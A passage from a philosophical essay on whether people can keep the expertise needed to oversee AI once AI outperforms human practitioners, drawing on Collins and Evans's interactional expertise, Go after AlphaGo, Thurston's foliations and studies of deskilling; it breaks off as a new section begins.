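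Dreyfus thought people become experts through bodily practice, and he never accepted that talk could replace it. The philosopher Evan Selinger, who took up the argument with him, said Madeleine was a poor counterexample because she did have a body, with a front and a back, and could extrapolate from what she had experienced to what she had not. Ribeiro and Lima add that she was fed, washed and carried about, and was a daughter and a friend.

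Collins and Evans grant all this for the sake of argument, but ask what would stop Madeleine from extrapolating further, to other people's lives or even to gravitational wave physics, if she had enough conversations with physicists. Conversation is the obvious source of her opinions about things she had never done. They also point to the division of labour on large projects, where specialists criticise and coordinate one another's work without doing it. Collins and Evans see no way for them to manage this except through a shared language.

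The argument from the division of labour is weaker than it looks, because the specialists on a physics project have usually trained in the same laboratories and lecture rooms before they divide up the work, so they share some practice as well as talk. Madeleine and Collins are better cases, but they count more against Dreyfus's strong view than against Selinger's milder one, because if a learner needs some bodily experience to extrapolate from, nearly everyone has it.

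On Selinger's view, then, someone who learned drug design only from a machine's text would already have the necessary body. They have measured liquids in a kitchen and swallowed pills, and could build on that experience. This would become harder as the AI's methods moved further from anything people do with their hands. On Dreyfus's view, neither the machine's text, however good, nor conversation with human chemists could give them a real understanding. Only people who had practised drug design would ever have understood it, so if the chemists' talk ended, everyone else would lose just the illusion of understanding.

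### The objection from physical closeness

Ribeiro and Lima's main objection is that how well a person understands a practice depends on the kind of immersion the person has had. They distinguish three kinds: talk alone, talk combined with being near enough to see the work, and doing the work. Ribeiro had studied the training of mine workers, and he and Lima cite trainees and translators who found that getting close to the work helped them. They say there is no example of anyone acquiring interactional expertise from talk alone. Collins is no exception, since he had spent years visiting the physicists' sites.

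Collins and Evans answer that seeing the work may speed up learning without being necessary for it, and that trainees' reports cannot show what a longer immersion in talk would have achieved. They also doubt that site visits teach much physics. A visitor to LIGO sees long concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of displays that Collins himself mostly cannot read. The visits helped him mainly by bringing him near people he needed to talk to and giving him something to chat about when they met again.

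Their best example is a story about TAMA, a smaller interferometer in Tokyo that had unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the tube that carried the beam. Collins's host told him that this could not be right, because knocking or shaking the tube made no difference to the output. At a conference in Kyoto, Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, and Collins changed Sanders's mind by describing the shaking test. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself or only heard about it, but Sanders certainly had only the description.

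But Sanders ran a project full of beam tubes, so he could fill out the description from experience. The story shows that talk can pass practical knowledge between people who already know the field. The dispute is over whether it could do the same for someone who had never been near an interferometer. Collins and Evans rely here on the example of blind people, who cannot have watched tennis as adults. They concede that the experiment is imperfect. Blind people can hold a tennis ball and hear one struck, and judging whether a ball was out is very different from a technical specialism. Ribeiro and Lima therefore seem right that nobody has demonstrated understanding from talk alone in a science, although they have not shown it to be impossible.

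A person who learned only from a machine's text would be an even purer case of learning from language alone than the blind, because there would be no practitioners at work to stand beside. If being close to a practice helps because people learn from seeing equipment and materials, a visit to the AI's automated laboratory could make up part of the loss. Collins and Evans believe closeness helps mainly by bringing learners together with talkative practitioners. If they are right, a visit would do little good, because the laboratory would have no practitioners.

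### A looser standard

Plaisance and Kennedy accept that talk can produce interactional expertise but think Collins and Evans require too much for it. They would return to the 2002 description of someone who can "interact interestingly" with practitioners, and stop using the imitation game as the test. Their example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research to challenge how doctors tested drugs. They argued that the usual requirement to prove a drug safe before prescribing it made little sense for patients who were dying without treatment, and researchers changed their procedures. The activists might well have failed an imitation game, because they did not talk like doctors and openly disagreed with them.

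Plaisance and Kennedy conclude that the imitation game rewards people for sounding like the experts, though much of an interactional expert's value lies in thinking differently from them. They quote Selinger and John Mix, who suggested that interactional expertise could also be shown by a conversation that leads both the practitioner and the interactional expert to re-examine something they had assumed.

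Collins and Evans deny that they made the game a requirement. They treat it as one way to check a claim to expertise, and they agree that most fieldworkers would fail it. They object more strongly to the looser definition, because it could admit people who merely have strong views. During the controversy over the MMR vaccine, some parents who had watched their children develop symptoms of autism after vaccination were certain that the vaccine was the cause. Their deep engagement with the question did not enable them to tell which scientific papers specialists took seriously, and Collins and Evans want a definition that excludes them.

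The two sides are closer than they sound. Plaisance and Kennedy still expect an interactional expert to be fluent and to have spent time in the experts' community, so their definition would not automatically cover someone who had learned only from a machine's text. It would, however, require less fluency from such a person. The official needs someone who can notice a dangerous assumption in a drug's design, and changing the definition cannot make anyone better at that.

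The dispute also affects how to check what someone has learned from machine text. An imitation game needs a judge who practises, and if no human practised at the frontier, only an AI could be the judge. Selinger and Mix's test looks easier to apply, since a person can question an AI system and see whether it revises its view. But the system might revise its view because the person insisted rather than because the objection was good, and someone who had learned the field only from that system would have trouble telling which had happened.

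## Whether a practice language outlives the people who practise

The second half of premise 2 is the parasitism claim, that people lose interactional expertise once practitioners' talk stops. The argument relies heavily on this claim, because if people kept what they had learned, those who understand drug design today could question a machine's designs for the rest of their lives, and might teach others to do the same.

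Collins and Evans say very little about what happens to a practice language without its practitioners, beyond suggesting that it would "atrophy, or become distorted", which they say "needs testing philosophically and practically". They do not say how long this would take. The questions they say the idea has already prompted are about how people acquire interactional expertise and whether seeing the work speeds this up. Their checklist for anyone who claims this expertise covers how much time the person has spent in the specialists' conversation, but not how long ago. They describe interactional expertise as a matter of "being, or having been" deeply immersed among specialists, which suggests that past immersion can be enough.

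An overseer whose language had become distorted would also be more dangerous than one who had fallen silent, because officials would still be listening. People struggle for words when their language has atrophied, and probably notice, but they go on talking easily when it has become distorted. For example, sailors used "by and large" of a ship sailing both towards the wind and away from it. People ashore picked up the phrase and now use it to mean "on the whole", without any sense of having forgotten something.

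### The talking lion

Collins and Evans base the claim on the idea that a society cannot form and develop unless its members constantly use both a language and the practices that go with it. In Collins's example, people would not understand a talking lion because "the large majority of its friends and acquaintances had lion-like bodies", but a cub raised among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do.

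This leaves open what happens to the individual if the community changes. Suppose the lion cub grows up, and the people around it then give up chairs and sit on the floor. The lion never sat on chairs, so its habits don't change, and it presumably still knows what a chair is. It could teach its cubs about chairs, but it has never used one, and nobody would correct it if it misremembered what makes a chair uncomfortable. If people in another country then invented a new kind of seat, the lion would have no word for it.

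Practice might be necessary to create a practice language, to pass it on to new speakers, or to keep it up to date. The lion passage is mainly about creation, and a language that needed a practice to form does not obviously need one to survive. Latin outlived its native speakers by many centuries because priests, lawyers and scholars used it in their own work, so it is not an example of a language that survived without any practice.

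### How fast each loss would work

The need for practice in creating a language would matter as soon as a new method appeared. Suppose an AI designs drugs using a property of molecules that no chemist has measured or named. If words for that property can come only from people working with it, no human language for it will form. But nobody would have lost anything, and chemists could still talk about older methods as well as before.

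A practice language would take lifetimes to disappear. If the youngest drug designer is thirty when people stop designing drugs, somebody may be able to talk about the work from experience for another fifty years. After that, learners could talk only to people who had learned the language through conversation alone.

If the strong interactional hypothesis is true, a person who has only the language can be as fluent as a practitioner. A pupil who learns by conversation should then do equally well with either as a teacher, and so should the pupil's own pupils. Collins and Evans could reply that the hypothesis describes the best case, and that real teachers would pass on slightly less than they learned. If each generation passed on nine-tenths of what it had learned, about 59 per cent would be left after five handovers. Practitioners can replace some of what they lose, because their work goes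 wrong when they misunderstand something, but people who only talk have no such check. This is a reasonable defence of the parasitism claim, though it implies that the decay is slow, and nobody has measured the rate.

How quickly a language goes out of date depends on how quickly the work changes. The best evidence is Collins's 2015 test. He had been spending less time with the physicists and gave an outdated answer about the Einstein Telescope, but four physicists in the field still marked him almost as high as the practitioners. This is one person who had not lost touch altogether, but his case suggests a fluent speaker can remain useful for years when people are doing the work and it changes at their pace. If machines replaced the standard methods every few months, the same speaker might be badly out of date within a year.

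Some insider knowledge would lose its value even sooner. Collins and colleagues list factors that gravitational wave physicists have considered when judging one another's results, such as whether the experimenter worked in industry or at a university, the experimenter's nationality, and how far they trusted someone they had worked with before. This knowledge is about particular people, so it would be of little use once those people stopped producing results to judge, even if nobody had forgotten any physics.

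The argument's conclusion is about the frontier practice, so it depends most on the claim about keeping up. The claim about passing the language on supports a different conclusion, that over a longer period people would stop understanding even the older human methods.

But a language can go out of date even among people who practise, so this is not really parasitism. Suppose that human chemists carry on designing drugs in their own way while machines move on to something better. The chemists practise every day and talk constantly, so their language does not decay, but it describes methods that the best work no longer uses. Premise 2 would therefore be easier to defend if it said only that people fall behind a changing practice unless they hear about the changes. That is much less controversial than saying that a language decays when nobody practises, but it is also a weaker premise, because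 people might hear about the changes from someone, or something, other than a human practitioner.

### Learning from people who do not practise

The philosopher of science Mads Goddiksen challenged the parasitism claim in a 2014 paper that also formed part of his doctoral dissertation. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Interdisciplinary Science Education* (2014), his introduction to the dissertation, he uses "expertise" to mean a set of skills that enable a person to perform a certain task. On that definition, it does not matter whom people learned the skills from.

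*Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) sets out Goddiksen's reasoning and replies to it. He argues that working scientists teach undergraduates the basic vocabulary of physics, but that the students usually have more contact with teaching assistants, who are more likely to be what he calls "advanced interactional experts". He infers that people sometimes gain interactional expertise without much contact with contributory experts. He also sees "no principled reason" why people could not gain a basic form of it by reading primary sources alone. If he is right, non-practitioners could learn a practice language from each other or from texts long after the last practitioner had gone.

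Reyes-Galindo and Duarte concede much of this. They use Collins's three types of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but for practical reasons have not, such as a step that a textbook leaves out of a solution. A student can get it from a classmate or by persistence. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, and they see no reason in principle why someone could not acquire it alone, given enough time watching skilled people. Collective tacit knowledge is maintained by a social group and gained by immersion in it. It includes a sense of which papers are out of date and which questions are worth asking. They say that nobody can get this from books or exercises. They cite as an example Collins's suggestion that he would be more likely than a half-trained graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational wave physics, though perhaps not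 a relevant solution.

Collins and Evans agree that teaching assistants have some expertise, possibly both interactional and contributory, but say it is expertise in science as taught in classrooms. Frontier research is a different social world, and students in a classroom are far from immersed in it.

Goddiksen's critics have the better case on how people learn the language of research. In Collins's 2015 test, physicists from other specialisms did much worse than he did, despite their extensive classroom training in physics. But the critics' argument relies on a definition. If collective tacit knowledge is defined as what people acquire through immersion, it is true by definition that they cannot acquire it any other way. The critics need to show that judges of specialist work depend on this knowledge, and the misreading of the AZT papers in South Africa is better evidence for that than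 the definition is.

Neither reply does much to settle whether people lose the language, because both are about learners. Someone who has spent twenty years among researchers already has the collective tacit knowledge, and neither reply shows that it would fade. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte also don't show that the group has to include practitioners. A department of people who talk physics all day is a social group in which a student can be immersed, even if none of them practises it.

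Collins and Evans's remark about classrooms suggests what would happen in such a department. If machines took over drug design and universities went on teaching it, a language of drug design would survive among lecturers and students, refreshed by the practice of teaching. Its speakers would be good at tidy problems with known answers. Over time the language would probably come to fit those problems and become less suited to the untidy ones that drug designers face. This would support Goddiksen's claim that the language need not die out, but it would no longer be the language of the frontier, as Collins and Evans argue.

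The same reasoning applies to fields in which people keep some of the practical work. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe Duarte's research on palaeoclimatology, the study of past climates. Laboratory technicians in this field wash sediment cores and prepare samples for analysis, which they can do without understanding the theory. Interpreting the data requires a thorough knowledge of how other people produced it and of the history of the Earth's climate, and only people who contribute at this level are listed as authors on the field's papers. If machines did the interpreting and people went on washing the cores, palaeoclimatology would still have human practitioners, but talking to them would do little to help an overseer judge whether a conclusion about the climate was sound.

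### Experts who have left the field

Retired experts seem an obvious test of the claim, since they have stopped practising and many have lost touch with those who still do. One example would be a physicist who built gravitational wave detectors, retired ten years ago and has not spoken to a colleague since. She can probably still explain why the detectors have the design they do, and could ask their director the kind of question Collins asked Barish. But she could not say which of the last ten years' papers her former colleagues take seriously. By Collins and Evans's checklist, which asks whether a person knows this without a formal explanation, she has lost something important. Yet it would be odd to say she no longer understands the physics.

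Strictly, the parasitism claim does not cover a retired physicist, because Collins and Evans apply it to interactional expertise "on its own", which means people such as Collins, who never practised. Having done the work may make the language last longer, because she can remember what it was like when a mirror would not stay aligned. If so, practice gives people something that talk does not, which would support Dreyfus's view. If retired physicists and retired fieldworkers forget at the same rate, that would support the strong interactional hypothesis. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the questions from Collins's test at intervals after they leave the field.

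A harder case is that of Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two scientists who disputed that HIV causes AIDS and whose views contributed to Mbeki's decision about antiretroviral drugs. Collins and Evans give them as examples of people who have interactional expertise, and so can still speak the language, but who should sometimes have no say because their *contributory* expertise is outdated.

This is hard to reconcile with the checklist, because an interactional expert should have known that specialists were not divided over the treatment Mbeki rejected. Perhaps the two had lost that part of their interactional expertise as well, or they may have known what the specialists thought and decided that the specialists were wrong. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte point out that scientists on opposite sides of a dispute often accuse each other of harming the field, and both sides may be highly expert. The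 damage done in South Africa is therefore not evidence that anybody's language had decayed.

The case is more useful as a warning about relying on former experts. A politician cannot easily tell whether a distinguished scientist's knowledge is current, because an outdated expert may sound just like an up-to-date one. In South Africa, Mbeki could have asked people who were then doing the research. If no human community were doing current research, the only people left to ask would be former experts, and two who disagreed might both be out of date.

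### Rebuilding a practice from its texts

A practice language might also survive in writing, for someone to revive later. Collins's study of the TEA laser gives one reason for doubt, because it found that written descriptions could not replace time spent with people who had built one. The builders evidently knew things they had not written down, perhaps without realising that these things mattered. That knowledge will still be missing from the papers after the builders have died, when nobody can ask them about it.

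However, the study is about building a laser rather than understanding talk about lasers, so it bears only indirectly on interactional expertise. It also does not imply that the knowledge would be permanently lost. The people who built the first TEA laser had no earlier builders to learn from and found out what worked by trial and error. Others could do so again, starting from the papers.

Historians of science sometimes do something similar when they rebuild old instruments and repeat old experiments. Suppose a historian repeats a nineteenth-century measurement of the heat that friction produces in water. The published account gives the weights, the distances and the rise in temperature. She follows it, but her readings are erratic. After some weeks she suspects that her body heat is disturbing the thermometer, so she learns to stand further back and work faster. She now understands why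 the account includes a sentence about the temperature of the room, which had seemed unnecessary.

In Reyes-Galindo and Duarte's terms, she has recovered relational tacit knowledge and some somatic tacit knowledge. Collective tacit knowledge is harder to recover. She cannot learn from her thermometer readings which rival measurements physicists of the time trusted, or which objections they would have laughed at. She may learn some of this from letters and notebooks, but she has to read them as an outsider, without anyone to correct her.

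She recovered as much as she did because she took up the practice again. When she had only read about it, one sentence had seemed pointless to her. This supports Collins and Evans's view that a language depends on somebody's practice, but it also suggests that a lapse need not be permanent. People who had given up designing drugs could go back to it, with the old papers as a guide, and some of the old language would probably return as they worked.

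That would not bring them up to the frontier. The historian has an advantage they would lack, because today's physics has overtaken the science she is studying. She learned to use a thermometer at school, and she can use modern theory to predict roughly what her readings should be and so recognise when they are wrong. People trying to learn an AI's methods from its written output would be studying a science more advanced than their own. They could repeat a procedure and see whether it gave the stated result, but when it failed they would have no better theory for judging whether the mistake was theirs or the AI's.

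## Whether being outperformed by AI ends a human community of experts

Drug designers would be in that position only if they had stopped work, or if their methods had fallen behind the machines'. Premise 3 assumes that one of these must happen once AI outperforms every human practitioner. But people still play chess for a living, even though machines have been beating the best human players since 1997.

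### Four states of a field

Suppose AI becomes better than every chemist at designing drugs. The chemists' field could then be in any of four states.

| State | What the chemists do | Could an overseer learn the frontier practice from their talk? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperformance | They design drugs, but the machines design better ones | Yes, if both use the same methods |
| Displacement | Nobody pays or asks them to design drugs, though some may carry on | Yes, if enough of them carry on and both use the same methods |
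| Abandonment | They have all stopped designing drugs | No, except from what they remember |
| Divergence | They design drugs by methods that the best work no longer uses | No |

The argument that AI would end a human community of experts depends on people abandoning the practice or AI's practice diverging from theirs. Being outperformed does not by itself cause either. The world chess champion outperforms every club player, but they play the same game and can discuss it. A spreadsheet adds up a company's accounts faster than any bookkeeper, but bookkeepers can still describe what it does.

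Premise 3 helps the argument only if "practice" means a way of working and not a standard of work. Someone could rescue the premise by defining the frontier practice so narrowly that only the best performer takes part in it, which would exclude anyone AI outperformed. But that definition would also exclude most human experts today. Few of the physicists who taught Collins can have been the best in their field, and he still learned its language from them.

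Losing paid work to machines does not end a community of experts either. Factories have long made jumpers more cheaply than anyone can by hand, yet many people still knit for pleasure. Their talk would help someone judge a hand-knitted jumper. It would help much less in judging the program for an industrial knitting machine, but that is because the machine works differently, not because the knitters are unpaid.

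### How far ahead AI is

How soon the argument might apply to a field depends on how close AI is to overtaking the people in it, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

AI has come furthest on problems with definite answers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, though Epoch has since corrected the problems. But mathematicians chose these problems, and choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

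Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no fixed target. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

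The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but were much worse at judging what those experiments had established. One tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the human authors found most serious, but had listed them among many minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats.

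The study is small, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but companies have released stronger models since. For now, the study is some evidence that AI does not outperform every human practitioner of AI research. The reviewers were also judging downward, because they had spent months on the question and had more expertise in it than the agents.

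### Chess and Go

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones, is a better test of premise 3 because the machines' lead is beyond dispute. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a match against KataGo, a free program. Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *Ten years after Lee Sedol* that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. Shin won the second by four and a half points, but the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reported in *Humanity's counterattack* that he began it with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

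People have nevertheless gone on playing Go. About 9.2 million South Koreans knew how to play in 2015 and 8.83 million in 2023, according to figures from a Korean Go association in Dong-Ilbo's *Ten years after the AlphaGo shock* (2026). The number fell by only 4 per cent, but it includes everyone who learned before AlphaGo, so it would fall slowly even if hardly anyone took up the game.

People are still entering the Go profession. In Japan, the Nihon Ki-in's *Announcement of players admitted for winter 2027* names two new professionals who qualified through the Go organisation's examination, which ended in November 2026. Both are teenagers who joined its trainee scheme in the 2020s, when everyone knew that machines played better. One is the first professional player from Thailand. In Seoul, about 30 people aged 11 to 19 are training for the profession at a single school, according to Kyunghyang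 Shinmun's *Ryu Dong-wan on the future of Korean Go in the AI age*.

So Go players have reached neither displacement nor abandonment. It is harder to say whether they have reached divergence, because they have tried to follow the machines. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of many professional games, found that players' first 50 moves matched AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016. Fanatical Futurist (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Shin's moves matched AI's 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent. Professionals have largely discarded the standard openings they grew up with, so the openings they discuss today are mostly the machines'.

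An official of the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees the professional game in Korea, told Segye Ilbo in *Professionals' study groups wither* that people often depart from AI's line of play because they cannot keep up with its precise reading. A fight in the centre often follows. Professionals still cannot fully explain many of AI's moves. Their talk therefore shows partial divergence from the frontier practice, describing it quite well in the opening and less well after that.

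Human experts' ability to keep up with AI depends on their access to it. Go players can run KataGo themselves and see every move it makes. Hong Min-pyo, who manages the South Korean national team, told Dong-A Ilbo that professionals would be much weaker without KataGo, because China does not release the program its own players use. Chemists would fall behind faster than Go players if a company kept its drug-design system secret, or published the molecules but not the work that led to them.

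Despite the partial divergence, human judgement of the machines still has value, because ordinary practitioners can recognise some mistakes made by a system that is far better overall. Dong-A Ilbo also describes research from 2023 in which people won more than nine games in ten against KataGo by leading it to overestimate its position. According to the newspaper, any amateur who looked at the whole board could have seen that KataGo was in trouble.

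### What happened to the players' talk

The number of players is only part of what matters, because a field's practitioners could in principle all remain but stop talking to one another.

Something like this may be happening in Go. The same official told Segye Ilbo that before AI, playing a professional and reviewing the game together was considered the best way to study. Now players analyse their games with programs. Group study has gradually faded, and Sosohoe, a long-established study group for professionals, has lost the basis for its activities. At the Korea Baduk Association, powerful processors have replaced the shelves of books on openings and famous players' games. Jin Si-young, a national team coach, told Dong-A Ilbo that players now mainly study games that AI systems have played against each other, because the quality is much higher.

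The journalist and novelist Chang Kang-myoung interviewed 30 current and former Go professionals and six other Go experts for his book *The future came first* (the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's translation of the title). According to the book's description on the catalogue site Margins, professionals had to discard theories they had known all their lives and relearn Go from AI. Many also lost their position as the highest authorities on the game, in which they had taken pride.

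Anicker (2025) studied 271 hours of transcribed chess commentary and concluded that superhuman programs had changed who has authority in professional chess, changed what the game means, and created new social roles. Commentators still discuss the games, but streams may now show an AI evaluation of the position beside the board, so viewers no longer have to rely on the commentators to know who is winning.

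If this is typical, someone who wanted to learn Go as Collins learned physics would find plenty of professionals but would less often see them work things out together. Much of what Collins learned came from hearing physicists disagree, and players who can get the best move from a program have less reason to argue about it. But players still have to ask why a move is best, and a program that only recommends moves gives no explanation. At an event marking ten years since AlphaGo, Shin said he wanted to play Go he could explain, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported.

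Most of the evidence for this loss comes from recollections by players and officials, and nobody seems to have measured how much professionals talked before or talk now. Players also still learn from other people. The Nihon Ki-in lists both of its new professionals as pupils of the same master.

### Fields valued for their results

Go survives largely because people want to watch other people play it. Kim Ji-seok, a professional with 1,000 career wins, told Dong-A Ilbo that fans care less about the right answer than about seeing two people do their best to win. Vazquez Nunez writes in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* that human chess has flourished online, while no more than a few hundred people at a time follow the yearly computer championship.

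Patients with heart failure have no such interest in who designed their drug. If AI designs better drugs for less money, drug companies have little reason to keep paying chemists to compete with it. Chemists would find it harder than knitters or Go players to carry on for pleasure, because designing drugs requires a laboratory, expensive materials and, eventually, patients. In fields like this, experts displaced by AI would probably abandon the work.

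*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, by the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), argues that AI will make experts more valuable. AI systems often produce answers without steps that people can follow, and they still make things up. He therefore thinks that very skilled people have to check AI's answers at the frontier of research, and that the world will need more of these people as AI produces more answers. Machines could do some of the checking, but he thinks they would also be opaque and would need checking and repair themselves.

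This is a good reason to want experts, but it may not lead anyone to employ them. A drug company could rely on trials instead, and might accept an occasional expensive failure if that cost less than keeping a department of chemists. Schliesser expects checking to become harder and more costly as people understand a field less well, which would make each expert more valuable but harder to train. Even if companies kept enough people to direct and check the machines, those people might no longer be practising drug design.

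People value some fields both for their results and for the pleasure of doing the work. Mathematics is one of them, and it has the best-documented case of a single dominant performer driving others away.

### How a field of mathematics emptied

William Thurston recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that he took up foliations as a graduate student. A foliation divides a space into layers, a little like the grain in a piece of wood. The subject was popular, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one establishing exactly which spaces of a certain broad kind can have a foliation.

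Within a couple of years, mathematicians began to leave the study of foliations. They advised one another not to enter the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and Thurston soon turned to other topics too.

Thurston thought the subject still had good questions. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he had called for more work on it, especially by the geometrical methods of his predecessors, in the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field. He gave two other explanations for the field's decline. His papers relied on background knowledge he had picked up from other people and did not explain, so newcomers found them very hard to learn from. He had also supposed that mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand things for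 themselves and get credit for proving theorems, and he had left them little prospect of either.

Understanding of foliations suffered severely. In 1993, Thurston thought few mathematicians understood anything close to what had been the state of the art in those years. He explained that such understanding can disappear even when the papers survive. Mathematicians who talk to each other can keep ideas alive for years even though their papers record them badly, but newcomers take what they read more literally, and the formal machinery gradually replaces the thinking behind it. Collins and Evans predicted a similar distortion for practice languages, although Thurston believed it happened even in fields that still had practitioners, and that younger mathematicians partly offset it by rediscovering ideas for themselves.

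When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he tried to avoid repeating this. He wrote notes meant to convey how he thought and sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He was also slow to publish everything he could prove, which left theorems for others to prove, and the field thrived.

This is limited evidence, because it is one man's account of his own influence, with no data on how many people left or why. He observed that mathematicians follow fashions and find it hard to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who share their interest, so a small exodus could have grown by itself. A few people also stayed or arrived later, and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* describes recent work in which Gaël Meigniez built on Thurston's ideas to show that a 1965 theorem about foliations in three dimensions does not extend to higher dimensions.

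Still, the case shows how outperformance could lead to abandonment, which premise 3 leaves unexplained. Thurston's rivals could still work on foliations, but they stopped expecting the work to be worthwhile. An AI that proved theorems faster than any human might have the same effect on all of mathematics. Mathematicians could ask the AI to explain its background assumptions, which might solve the first of Thurston's problems, but the AI would leave them even fewer theorems to get credit for.

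Mathematicians who gave up foliations could move to a subject where Thurston was not working. If AI were ahead in every subject, moving would gain them nothing, and it is hard to predict whether they would stay where they were or leave mathematics altogether. Universities could influence that choice by giving credit for understanding and explaining a result as well as for proving it first, as Thurston wanted.

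### Beginners and jobs

A community can also end because nobody joins it. Mid-career experts may keep their jobs for decades while employers stop hiring the beginners who would have replaced them. In that case, the number of practitioners would for some time be a poor indicator of the community's prospects.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which continues a study of US payroll records begun in 2025, reports signs of this. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The paper did not find that workers in general were losing their jobs to AI.

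Remote work, rather than AI, may be the reason for the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are mostly done at a computer, so people can do them from home. Beginners learn a good deal from sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Employment of young people in these occupations would then fall even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that jobs suited to remote work did not by themselves account for their results, but remote work could still explain part of the gap.

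Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would be much too small to support premise 3. A profession can still exist with a fifth fewer young recruits, and Collins and Evans thought that a dozen or so people could hold the expertise in a scientific controversy. The figure also covers whole occupations, and a small group at the frontier of one could be growing while the occupation shrinks. It would be more worrying if the gap kept widening, or if firms stopped hiring beginners for particular kinds of work, because experienced workers can only come from people who were given the chance to start.

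### Losing skills and failing to learn them

People can also stay in their jobs and get worse at them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the software after they had begun to use it routinely.

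*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of that size, but the range of plausible values is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

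A fall like this matters because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts. The review found no other study that measured deskilling directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a newer prospective trial that used a Norwegian quality measure, also describes the evidence on this question as scarce.

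Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with such software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so a couple of unusually good trainees could have produced the difference. Both results could also be right, because software that points out growths might teach beginners what to look for but make experienced doctors less watchful.

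Neither study measured how well the doctors could talk about their work. A doctor who misses a few more adenomas has lost a little contributory expertise, but can presumably discuss colonoscopy as fluently as before, so an overseer could still learn the language from them. It would matter more to the argument if people never acquired the expertise.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks using a Python library that was new to them. They chose at random who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

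Because the researchers assigned people at random, this study is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish one. It also comes closer to testing interactional expertise, since the quiz covered understanding the library's concepts and reading code as well as finding errors. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

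The experiment covered one library and one short session, and the participants had little reason to remember it afterwards. A programmer who has to keep a system running for years will eventually need to understand it, and may learn then what the assistant let them skip. But if AI became good enough to do the repairs as well, that need might never arise. A firm could then keep employing programmers who had never learned enough about its systems to explain them to an overseer.

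## Whether AI systems can be the practitioners one learns from

If a firm's programmers could not explain its systems, an overseer could ask the AI that wrote the code. According to Premise 4, this could not replace talking to people who did the work. The overseer might learn many facts from the AI but would not pick up a practice language.

Whether that is true in principle depends on what makes practitioners' talk worth learning from. Collins and Evans do not give a list, but their account suggests four conditions:

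1. The speakers do the work. Barish was in charge of building a detector when Collins argued with him about noise.
2. Doing the work changes how they talk. Collins's host at TAMA dismissed stray light as the cause of the noise because shaking the beam tube had made no difference.
3. They hold one another to shared standards. Weber lost his colleagues' attention when they stopped believing his results.
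4. They correct the learner. Barish told Collins that the noise he was worried about would be technical, not fundamental.

Someone who had only recordings of the physicists would benefit from the first three but not the fourth. AI systems are almost the opposite, because they will answer a learner at any hour, but it is less clear that they have a practice of their own to talk about.

### Collins's case against

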